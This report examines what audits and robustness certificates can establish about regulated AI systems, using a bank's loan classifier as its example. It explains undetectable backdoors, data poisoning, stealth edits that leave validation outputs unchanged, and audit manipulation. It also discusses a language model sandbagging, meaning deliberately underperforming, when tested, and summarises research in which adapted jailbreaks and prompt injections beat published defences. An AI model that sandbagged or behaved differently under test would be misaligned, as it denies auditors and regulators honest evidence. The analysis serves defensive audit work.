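# Stealth and Adversarial Attacks on Regulated AI Systems: What Audits and Certificates Can Establish

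## Audits of regulated AI systems and the points where an attacker can interfere

In an audit of an AI system, an auditor examines whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements, and reports the result. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, and lawmakers increasingly want evidence about these systems before anyone relies on them. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk, including robustness and cybersecurity. An audit should produce assurance, meaning confidence in a claim about the system that is justified by evidence others can check. But an attacker with the right access can make a system pass its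 tests and still fail on inputs the attacker chooses, and the audit records may look the same as those of a system nobody tampered with.

On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act defines a provider as the person or body that develops or commissions an AI system and then markets it, or puts it into service, under its own name. In an audit, the provider supplies the system and answers the auditor's questions. Conformity assessment is the legal procedure for showing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider may carry it out, or an outside body may test and certify the system. An audit is broader, because an auditor can also measure a company against a contract, an industry standard or its own public promises.

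### A bank, a supplier and a loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a possibly malicious company, Snoogle. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount.

Now add a regulator. The bank buys the finished classifier from a supplier, which sells it under its own name and so counts as the provider. The bank must satisfy the regulator that the classifier is accurate and robust, and an auditor has to report on both. (If the bank had commissioned the classifier and put its own name on it, the bank would be the provider, and would be answering questions about a model that somebody else had built.)

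The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy by running it on past applications that it held back and counting the mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues grant that a malicious supplier would struggle to lie about accuracy, but Snoogle, the supplier in their example, does not need to. It has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output when a trigger is present. It sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to alter a few details of their application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

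### From a claim to the evidence for it

"This classifier is robust" is too vague to test, so the auditor has to break it into smaller claims, find evidence for each, and argue that the evidence supports the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a notation for these claims, evidence, and arguments. For the bank, the smaller claims might be that the classifier decides correctly on people like the bank's customers, that a trivial change to an application does not flip the decision, that the model in use is the one the auditor tested, and that the auditor got the same answers a customer would get. A thousand correct decisions on past applications are evidence for the claim about customers, and the argument is that those applications resemble future ones.

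The notation also uses the term "defeater" for anything that undoes such reasoning. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an application that the classifier gets wrong after a one-euro change. An undermining defeater discredits the evidence, for example by showing that the supplier had seen the test applications beforehand. With an undercutting defeater, the evidence is sound but the claim doesn't follow from it, for example because the thousand test applications were honest and the claim also covers dishonest ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters. Its examples include mismatches between the scope of the evidence and the claim, and the form has a field for the assessor's assumptions about how representative the data are. A hidden backdoor is mostly an undercutting defeater, because the test result is true but doesn't support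 what the bank wants to tell the regulator.

An auditor with more access to a system can gather more evidence. Black-box access only allows the auditor to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also allows the auditor to inspect the model itself, including its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Casper and colleagues include the ability to train the model further under white-box access. They add a category, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation, and the provider's own test results.

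Sources differ on what white-box access includes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and training procedure but typically not the data, and Casper and colleagues leave out both code and data. An auditor who reports only "white-box access" therefore doesn't tell the regulator whether anyone examined the training data.

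People also disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system regardless of its internals. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They point out that a system has far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss. Their argument seems stronger than Google's when someone is hiding a fault. But white-box access also has limits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions,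 that for certain training methods a backdoor can stay hidden from any efficient examiner, even one who has the complete model.

### Why an attack differs from an error

Random sampling is likely to find common errors. Suppose the classifier gets one application in a hundred wrong, and the auditor draws a thousand past applications at random. The chance that all thousand are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. In general, if the classifier gets a share *p* of applications wrong, the probability that *n* random draws include no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a thousand draws include no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

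Snoogle's backdoor passes the audit. Here *p* is the share of ordinary applications that carry the trigger by accident, and the supplier chooses a trigger that keeps *p* close to zero. If *p* is one in ten million, a thousand draws miss the trigger with probability 0.9999. The auditor would need about seven million draws for an even chance of seeing it, and the supplier could respond with a rarer trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that a backdoor can be undetectable only if the inputs that activate it have vanishing density in the data the client would test on.

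The auditor's 0.3% figure is still correct for ordinary applications, but the classifier fails every time on customers of the profile-cleaning service. The same sample would also miss a rare accidental error, but hardly anyone would encounter that error, whereas an attacker sells people a way to exploit the flaw.

### Five points of interference

**The inputs.** An applicant can tamper with an application without access to anybody's computers, and a broker who submits many applications can learn from the replies which alterations work. An input deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards body NIST, reports that recent methods that work through queries alone typically need fewer than 1,000. Attackers may not need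 an algorithm. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. In 2013, after theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004, the teams of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples for neural networks and simpler models.

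The bank's auditor would see a good score and no trace of an attack in the classifier's files, because nobody has altered the classifier. The auditor would find the weakness only by also searching for adversarial inputs.

**The training data.** More people can affect the training data than the supplier may realise. They include the firm that sold the records, the supplier's own staff, anyone who can add to a public data set and, if the supplier keeps retraining on recent loans, the borrowers. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter, which Google kept updating on newly received mail.

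Crude poisoning lowers a model's accuracy, which the auditor notices. Backdoor poisoning leaves overall accuracy roughly unchanged but teaches the model to associate a trigger with an outcome. Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with BadNets. They put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels, so the classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. To do the same to the bank, an attacker could add records of invented past borrowers who share some odd detail and all repaid their loans. If the auditor saw only test results, the classifier would look good. Access to the training data might let the auditor spot the odd records, but Vassilev and colleagues report that methods for cleaning training data work better when the poison makes up a large part of the set than when it is stealthy.

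**The delivered model.** Someone who holds the finished model can edit it directly, without changing the data. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) lists possible attackers: a corrupt or disgruntled member of the development team, someone in an IT role where the system runs, or an outside firm that does the training. It also points to models shared through public repositories. In a stealth attack, the altered model gives the attacker's output on a chosen trigger, while its answers on the owner's secret validation set stay the same. A validation set is the collection of inputs and expected outputs that an owner or auditor uses to check a model; the AI Act's term for data that serve an independent final check is "testing data". Tyukin and colleagues found that the attacker doesn't need to see the validation set, so keeping it secret does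 not prevent the attack.

In Tyukin and colleagues' account, the owner recorded the system's expected answers before anyone tampered with it, and an auditor would find that the tampered system still gives them all. The auditor of a bank that buys from a dishonest supplier is worse off, because the bank has never had a clean model to compare with. White-box access would show the auditor the weights, but not which of them should be different.

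**The answers given to the auditor.** If the supplier hosts the classifier on its own servers, it receives the auditor's queries. A supplier who can recognise those queries can send them to a more compliant model, or correct the answers before returning them. This is audit manipulation, in which the auditor gets different answers from those that ordinary users get. The auditor would see consistent, compliant decisions that don't reflect the system customers use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but this holds only if the provider is honest. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

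Brundage and colleagues consider deception harder to rule out than error. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable AI systems, and only at the highest can an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. The bank's loan classifier is much simpler to examine than those systems, so deception may be easier to rule out, but a supplier who controls the connection has the same opportunity to deceive.

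**The system itself may behave differently under test.** The loan classifier can't do this unless someone has built in a trigger, because it is a fixed function from a handful of fields to a yes or a no. But suppose the bank replaces it with a system built around a language model, which reads payslips and letters and drafts the decision. Tests often look different from real correspondence, and the model may respond differently as a result. It may, for example, sandbag, which means performing worse on a test than it is able to. An auditor who checks whether the model can infer an applicant's religion from a letter might then record that it can't, when in daily use it can. Brundage and colleagues expect strategically low performance to become more likely as systems become more capable. Nobody needs access to the system for this to happen, and there may be no attacker at all, since training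 can produce the behaviour without anyone intending it. The auditor would see authentic outputs from the right model, but under conditions that don't recur once the bank starts using it.

### The five points in the NIST taxonomy

NIST published its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025, as voluntary guidance. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems, such as the loan classifier, from generative ones, such as a language model, then sort attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They don't cover ordinary inaccuracy. An attack on a predictive system can aim at availability (the service stops working properly), privacy (the system leaks information) or integrity (the system produces the output the attacker wants), and everything Snoogle sells is a violation of integrity. In the taxonomy, "black-box" and "white-box"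 describe how much the attacker knows, whereas in writing on audits they describe what the examiner can see.

| Point of interference | Class in the NIST index | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Evasion (NISTAML.022); black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | The inputs to the model in use, or only the ability to query it |
| Training data | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023); clean-label backdoor, where the attacker cannot set the labels (NISTAML.021) | Part of the training data, and later the inputs that carry the trigger |
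| Delivered model | Model poisoning (NISTAML.026); supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | The model's parameters or the source code |
| Answers given to the auditor | No class | |
| Change of behaviour under test | No class, unless someone planted it as a backdoor | |

The gaps probably come from the attackers and targets the taxonomy assumes. Its attackers, who can include suppliers in the supply-chain class, act against the people who build, run or use a system. It has no separate category for an examiner who depends on the provider for access and whom the provider may want to mislead. A regulator who turned the NIST index into an audit checklist would cover the bank's inputs, its training data and the delivered model, but would not check whether the auditor had tested the same classifier that customers use.

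## What tests and mathematical certificates show about inputs an attacker chooses

After the loan classifier decided a thousand past applications without an error, the bank's auditor could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.3%. The same calculation gives the number of tests needed for a stronger claim.

### How much *n* passed tests prove

The chance that *n* random applications all pass, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls as the error rate *p* rises. The auditor wants the largest *p* that would still let this happen 5% of the time, because any higher error rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

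*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the right-hand side is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can claim an error rate of at most 3 in 10,000. To claim at most one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would then need about 4.7 million tests.

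The bound doesn't cover an attacker's inputs, which come from outside the population the auditor sampled. Suppose a classifier misbehaves on one particular 32-bit pattern, about as much data as four typed characters. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns. If the auditor tests a million of them at random, the chance of hitting the bad one is about 0.02%, and the auditor would need about 3 billion tests for an even chance. After a million passed tests, the auditor could truthfully put the failure rate below 3 in a million, even though the classifier still misbehaves on that pattern.

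The same arithmetic limited software testing decades ago, even with no attacker involved. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered software for uses such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the permitted probability of failure is around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours. That is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. This assumes that every input has the same chance of causing a failure. Butler and Finelli point out that testers need even more data if that chance changes over time.

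They also examined two shortcuts. One is to remove bugs one at a time and extrapolate the trend. They fitted a line to data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, they would be very unlikely to fail together, because their small failure probabilities would multiply. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

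A provider who offers three models that vote faces the same objection, and perhaps a worse one. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) note in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that an image altered to deceive one AI system may deceive a range of them. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

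Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. The loan classifier is such a system. Testing it on 3 million applications, at a tenth of a second each, takes about three and a half days. Knowing the right answers is harder, because a bank learns only after years whether a borrower repaid, and it may not have 3 million settled loans to test with.

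### Searching for a failure

To learn how a system handles inputs an attacker chooses, an auditor has to choose inputs too. Tyukin and colleagues define an input *x* as having a δ-adversarial example if some other input within distance δ of *x* gets a different output. Attack-based testing searches for such an input. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how the output responds to a slight change in each part of the input, and use this to move the input directly toward the decision boundary. With only black-box access, the auditor has to infer which changes to make from the system's outputs.

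A successful search proves a weakness, because anyone can run the auditor's two inputs and see that the answers differ. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that it shows at most that a specific attack found nothing.

Attackers have repeatedly found ways around published defences. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe one such sequence in *Position*. Researchers trained models on adversarial examples to counter single-step attacks, and attackers responded with attacks that took several steps. Researchers then turned to a method called defensive distillation, which attackers also got past.

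Defences for language models have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider's text takes over a model that is working for someone else. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but they had typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used far more computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences, the fixed list had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran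 a competition with over 500 participants, who broke every defence in it.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. An auditor of the loan classifier might also care about the cost of an attack, since a broker will probably give up if the search costs more than the loan is worth. But an auditor whose own search fails on a small budget still learns little about what such a broker could do, because the broker may be better at searching.

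Whether a search finds a counterexample can depend heavily on the program doing the searching. VNN-COMP is a yearly competition between verifiers, programs that try either to prove a property of a neural network or to produce a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a set of 60 tasks in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. The most any verifier found was 45. Another found 7, and a third, given the same small networks, found none.

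There are also mathematical reasons to suspect that a failed search has missed something. Tyukin and colleagues proved that under certain conditions adversarial examples are nearly unavoidable. Take inputs described by *n* numbers, and a ball of radius *r* that contains a share ν of the data of some class A, all of which the classifier labels A. Suppose that from every point on the ball's surface, an input with a different label lies within distance Δ. Suppose also that the data don't bunch up inside the ball, so that their density is nowhere more than *C* times that of an even spread. Then a randomly drawn input has an adversarial example within distance ε + Δ with probability at least

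P(A) · (ν − *C*(1 − ε/*r*)ⁿ),

where P(A) is the share of all data that belongs to class A, and ε is any distance smaller than *r*. (If the formula comes out negative, the bound is simply zero.) The subtracted term vanishes as *n* grows, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, and so almost all the data do too. With ε at 1% of *r*, the factor (1 − ε/*r*)ⁿ is 0.95 for five inputs. For the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image it is less than one in ten trillion.

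The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with few inputs or to one whose data are concentrated. Real photographs are probably concentrated to some degree, since most arrangements of pixels look like static. The theorem is therefore a reason to be suspicious of image classifiers in general, but it doesn't settle the case of any particular one.

### Exact verification

A robustness certificate replaces the search with a proof that no change of a stated kind and size to a given input alters the output. In the general form given in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the verifier takes a network Φ, a set X of permitted inputs and a set S of unwanted outputs, and tries to show that Φ(x̃) lies outside S for every x̃ in X. For the bank, X might be all versions of one application that request between €20,000 and €20,099, and S might be the opposite decision.

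The simplest method is to push ranges through the network layer by layer. If a unit adds two numbers that each lie between 0 and 1, its result lies between 0 and 2. If the range at the last layer stays on one side of the decision threshold, the proof is complete. The ranges never leave out a possible value, but they are often too wide. If a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, the answer is always 0, but the range calculation allows anything from −1 to 1. Researchers call a method that relies on ranges alone sound but incomplete, because its proofs are valid but it may fail to certify a network that is robust.

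Exact methods resolve the doubtful cases by splitting them. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. If the verifier can't determine which a unit will do, it analyzes the two possibilities separately and calculates tighter ranges for each. With 30 such units, there may be more than a billion combinations to check.

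Clever shortcuts avoid most of this work on many networks, but probably no shortcut avoids it on all of them. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network would also solve a vast range of puzzles for which nobody has a fast method. One benchmark in VNN-COMP makes the connection concrete. Its designer took logical formulas made of yes-or-no variables and built a small ReLU network from each, so that the network can give a certain output only if some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. To verify the network is to solve the puzzle. (Four of the 13 verifiers solved all 100 of these, which had at most 100 variables. NP-hardness is about the worst cases, and many practical cases are easier.)

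Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The CIFAR-10 dataset has ten classes of small images, and TinyImageNet has 200. A permitted change of 2/255 means every colour value in the image may move by up to two of its 255 steps.

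| Data and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No verdict within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
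| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Most people would not notice a change of 8/255, and the best of these classifiers has a guarantee against it on little more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier also ran out of time on it more than twice as often (last column). If every unfinished case turned out to be robust, the wide network would score higher, at about 75% against 73%. An auditor who reports only the certified accuracy would hide that nobody knows which network is more robust.

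The size of network a verifier can handle depends heavily on the question. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and the winning verifier settled all 18 questions about it. Those questions covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image, so the result doesn't show that a verifier can certify a network of that size against every change a regulator might name. On much smaller networks that recognise traffic signs, no verifier proved robustness in any of 45 cases, and the best one found counterexamples in 36.

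Verifiers do better on small networks with few inputs. The competition includes 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 units and five inputs. When researchers first posed the 186 questions about these networks, some took days or never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Another benchmark, on control systems with two to six inputs, required verifiers to prove safety over the entire permitted range of inputs, not just near chosen examples. Three verifiers settled all 12 cases. This sort of proof might be possible for a loan classifier that takes only a few numbers, but a network that reads names and addresses has to take in many more.

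An exact check also works on a model that somebody has tampered with. Suppose Snoogle, the dishonest supplier, uses the last two digits of the requested amount as its trigger, and the auditor asks for a proof that no change to those digits flips the decision on a refused application. The claim is false, so a sound verifier cannot prove it and will either find the trigger or run out of time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay hidden from any efficient examiner, so against a skilled supplier the verifier may well run out of time. An auditor should therefore report unfinished cases.

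These methods are far from able to handle language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier with only black-box access may in the worst case have to try all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 units. White-box proofs don't yet cover many layers. The VNN-COMP benchmarks include transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these have only two or three layers and classify small images. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained guarantees for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but only for the attention calculations in its first two layers, not for the text it writes. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, on chatbot safety, the verifiers checked only a small classifier that sorts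 sentences after a language model has turned them into lists of numbers. Even so, they found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases.

The verifier may be wrong, too. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed program 94 times. On the benchmark of small transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the runner-up managed 61.5%. This may be a real advance, but Ladner and colleagues warn that a verifier that wrongly declares everything safe would also score well, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known adversarial examples. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume that the network calculates with perfect precision. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to output proofs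 that other programs can check. This would also help auditors, since regulators currently have to trust the verifier as well as the auditor.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets around the difficulty of analysing a large network by changing the system. The method adds random noise to an input many times over, runs the original classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Together, the original classifier and this procedure form a new, smoothed classifier. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each part of the input. Suppose the most common answer comes up with probability at least p_A and every other answer with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change to the input shorter than

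R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Length means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes.

Suppose an image has colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.5. If the classifier answers "cat" on 90% of noisy copies and gives no other answer on more than 10%, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker could then change one value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each, and the answer would still be "cat". If the classifier answered "cat" on 99% of the copies, the radius would be about 1.16.

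The proof for two classes considers the worst classifier consistent with what is known, which is only how often the original classifier answers "cat" on noisy copies of this image. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" that often, the one most easily pushed to "dog" has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length *d* shifts the noisy copies towards that boundary by *d*/σ standard deviations, and "cat" keeps its majority until *d* reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64 in the example. Every other classifier that answers "cat" equally often withstands changes at least as large. The proof uses no information about the original classifier's internal workings, so it applies to classifiers of any size or complexity.

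In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies with 99.9% confidence. If all *n* copies give the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/*n*), which is the 3/*n* calculation with a stricter confidence level. This bound limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ even when all 100,000 answers are identical, and ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

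Random samples can support a guarantee against an attacker here because the defender adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the input. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the model for each decision. If the bank tests the smoothed version but then runs the original without noise to save time, the certificate does not apply. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one full-size photograph. On a sample from ImageNet, a large photo collection, they certified 49% of photographs for changes of length up to 0.5 and 12% for changes up to 3. For loan applications, it is also unclear what adding bell-curve noise to an address would mean.

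### What a certificate leaves out

Both methods cover only the kind of change specified in the claim. Cullen and colleagues note that a limit on how much each pixel's value may change is unlikely to cover a slight rotation of the image, because rotation changes many pixels by a lot. Similarly, a proof about small changes to the requested amount doesn't cover a forged payslip.

A certificate also doesn't show that the certified answer is right. A classifier that approves every loan never changes its answer, so every application would get a perfect certificate. Cullen and colleagues conclude that even an input an attacker has altered can receive a certificate. The certified radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, so if the attack has already changed the answer, the certificate only shows how stable the attacker's answer is. The researchers add that attackers can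 use published certificates to narrow their search, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

A certificate for the loan classifier covers only the network, not the program that reads the application form, converts currencies or applies a final cut-off. Researchers also often have to simplify a system before they can verify it. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, the designers started from a database component that switches between several small networks. Verifiers handle such switching badly or not at all, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the component. A proof about that network doesn't cover the original component.

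Cullen and colleagues suggest that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, because people who hear the word "guaranteed" may drop their other precautions. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates. (ℓₚ stands for the usual ways of measuring the size of a change.) It argues that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement in security-critical uses, and that proofs end the cycle of defences and stronger attacks. Neither side disputes that a valid certificate rules out the attacks it covers, which no number of failed attacks can do. They disagree about what buyers will believe it covers. The critics seem to have the stronger case here, since a regulator who reads "certified robust" cannot tell from those words that the claim concerned changes of two steps in 255.

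### Robust and fragile networks with the same test results

Most certificates also hold only around the inputs certified. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that limits how far an auditor can expect good results on a large amount of data to carry over to other inputs.

Bastounis and colleagues show that a network can classify every training and validation example correctly and still be unstable on nearly half of them, meaning that arbitrarily small changes can flip its answer. They prove that such a network exists for every data distribution in an infinite family, in which "yes" and "no" examples are always at least some fixed distance apart. The networks take *n* numbers as input, where *n* is at least 2, and give a yes or a no. They have at least 2*n* units in the first layer,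 use ReLU or similar units, and end in a hard threshold. For *M* examples and any *q* between 0 and ½, at least (½ − *q*)*M* of the examples are unstable with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*q*²*M*). With 10,000 examples and *q* = 0.02, at least 4,800 are unstable with a probability of more than 99.9%.

A second network exists with the same architecture and the same perfect score on the same data, but it withstands all small changes up to a fixed size. The two networks' weights can be arbitrarily close. Training that only minimises errors on the data does not favour the robust network, and keeping the weights small doesn't help.

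The theorem shows only that this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues constructed their distributions so that data sit exactly on the fragile network's decision boundary, and the proof does not show that loan applications are distributed that way. An auditor who added a little noise to the validation data would also see widespread failures, because a random nudge changes the network's label for an unstable example with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. An auditor who measured only accuracy would miss these failures, which is a good reason never to accept an accuracy score as evidence of robustness.

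The last part of the theorem describes distributions for which the auditor can certify a network on every training and validation example, yet a future example can still be unstable to arbitrarily small changes. Bastounis and colleagues write that keeping this risk low would require certifying a data set whose size grows exponentially with *n*. For 30 inputs, 2³⁰ is already more than a billion. An ordinary applicant may be very unlikely to land on one of the unstable points, but an attacker would search for them.

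The bank could run the verifier on each new application before deciding, instead of relying on past data. It would then know that no small change to that application would alter the decision, but not whether a broker had already made such a change.

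## Changing a model without changing its test results

Two networks can give the same answers on a test set and very different answers elsewhere. In a stealth attack, someone edits a finished model to bring this about. Tyukin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020. They asked what an attacker could do by changing a single unit of the network, without having seen the owner's validation set. They set aside the easy case, in which the attacker has a copy of that set and could retrain a large network until it gave all the expected answers and one wrong one.

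Suppose the bank's supplier is honest but employs someone who is not. The supplier trains a sound loan classifier, records its outputs on a million past applications and locks the records away. The employee then edits the classifier so that it approves one peculiar application. Before delivery, the supplier runs the classifier on the million applications again and compares the outputs with the records.

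### The definition

Write F(u) for the number the original system computes from an input u, such as a score for approving a loan, and Fₐ(u) for the number the edited system computes. V is the validation set and u′ is the trigger. The edit is a successful ε-Δ stealth attack if

|F(u) − Fₐ(u)| ≤ ε for every u in V, and

|F(u′) − Fₐ(u′)| ≥ Δ.

The output changes by at most ε on every item of the validation set and by at least Δ on the trigger. If the bank approves scores above 0.5 and an applicant's score is 0.2, an edit with Δ = 0.4 can raise it to 0.6. With ε = 0.001, no score in the supplier's records would change by more than 0.001. With a ReLU unit, the attacker can achieve ε = 0, and the million outputs would then match the records exactly.

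Tyukin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't depend on whether any answer is correct. The owner compares the model's outputs with its earlier outputs, which is a stricter check than measuring accuracy. Someone who poisons training data only has to keep accuracy within the range the buyer expects, whereas a stealth attack can pass even a check that looks for any change in the outputs.

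### Why the validation set misses the trigger

A neural network turns each input into a list of *n* numbers, its latent representation, and the last layers compute the output from that list. Each list is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Assume that the points for all *M* validation inputs lie inside a ball of radius 1. A ReLU unit divides the space with a flat boundary. It outputs zero on one side, and on the other, active side, its output rises with distance from the boundary. An attack that adds such a unit succeeds if the trigger's point lies on the active side and all the validation points lie on the other.

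In the 2020 theorem, the attacker picks the trigger's point at random inside the ball and puts the boundary just short of it, at right angles to the line from the centre. A given validation point *x* spoils the attack only if it ends up on the trigger's side. The trigger positions for which this happens form a smaller ball, whose diameter is the line from the centre to *x*, so its radius is at most ½. In a plane, a disc of half the radius has a quarter of the area. In three dimensions the smaller ball has an eighth of the volume, and in *n* dimensions it has a share of 2⁻ⁿ. One validation point therefore spoils a random trigger with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, and *M* points together do so with probability at most *M* · 2⁻ⁿ. The attack succeeds with probability at least

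1 − *M* · 2⁻ⁿ.

With a million validation items and 30 dimensions, 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, so *M* · 2⁻ⁿ is about 0.00093 and the attack succeeds with a probability of at least 99.9%. With ten million items, this lower bound is still 99.1%. With a million items and 20 dimensions, it falls to about 5%, and with fewer dimensions it is useless. Each added dimension halves the upper limit on the attacker's chance of failure, and the owner would have to double the validation set to offset it.

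This is the limiting case of the formula 1 − *M*(1/(2γ))ⁿ, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the attacker leaves a wider gap between the trigger and the validation points. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee for a million items and 30 dimensions is 97.8%. A narrow gap requires large weights, because the unit's output has to rise from zero to Δ over a short distance. Tyukin and colleagues note that unusually steep responses are consistent with susceptibility to a stealth attack, so they might be a warning sign for an auditor who can see the weights.

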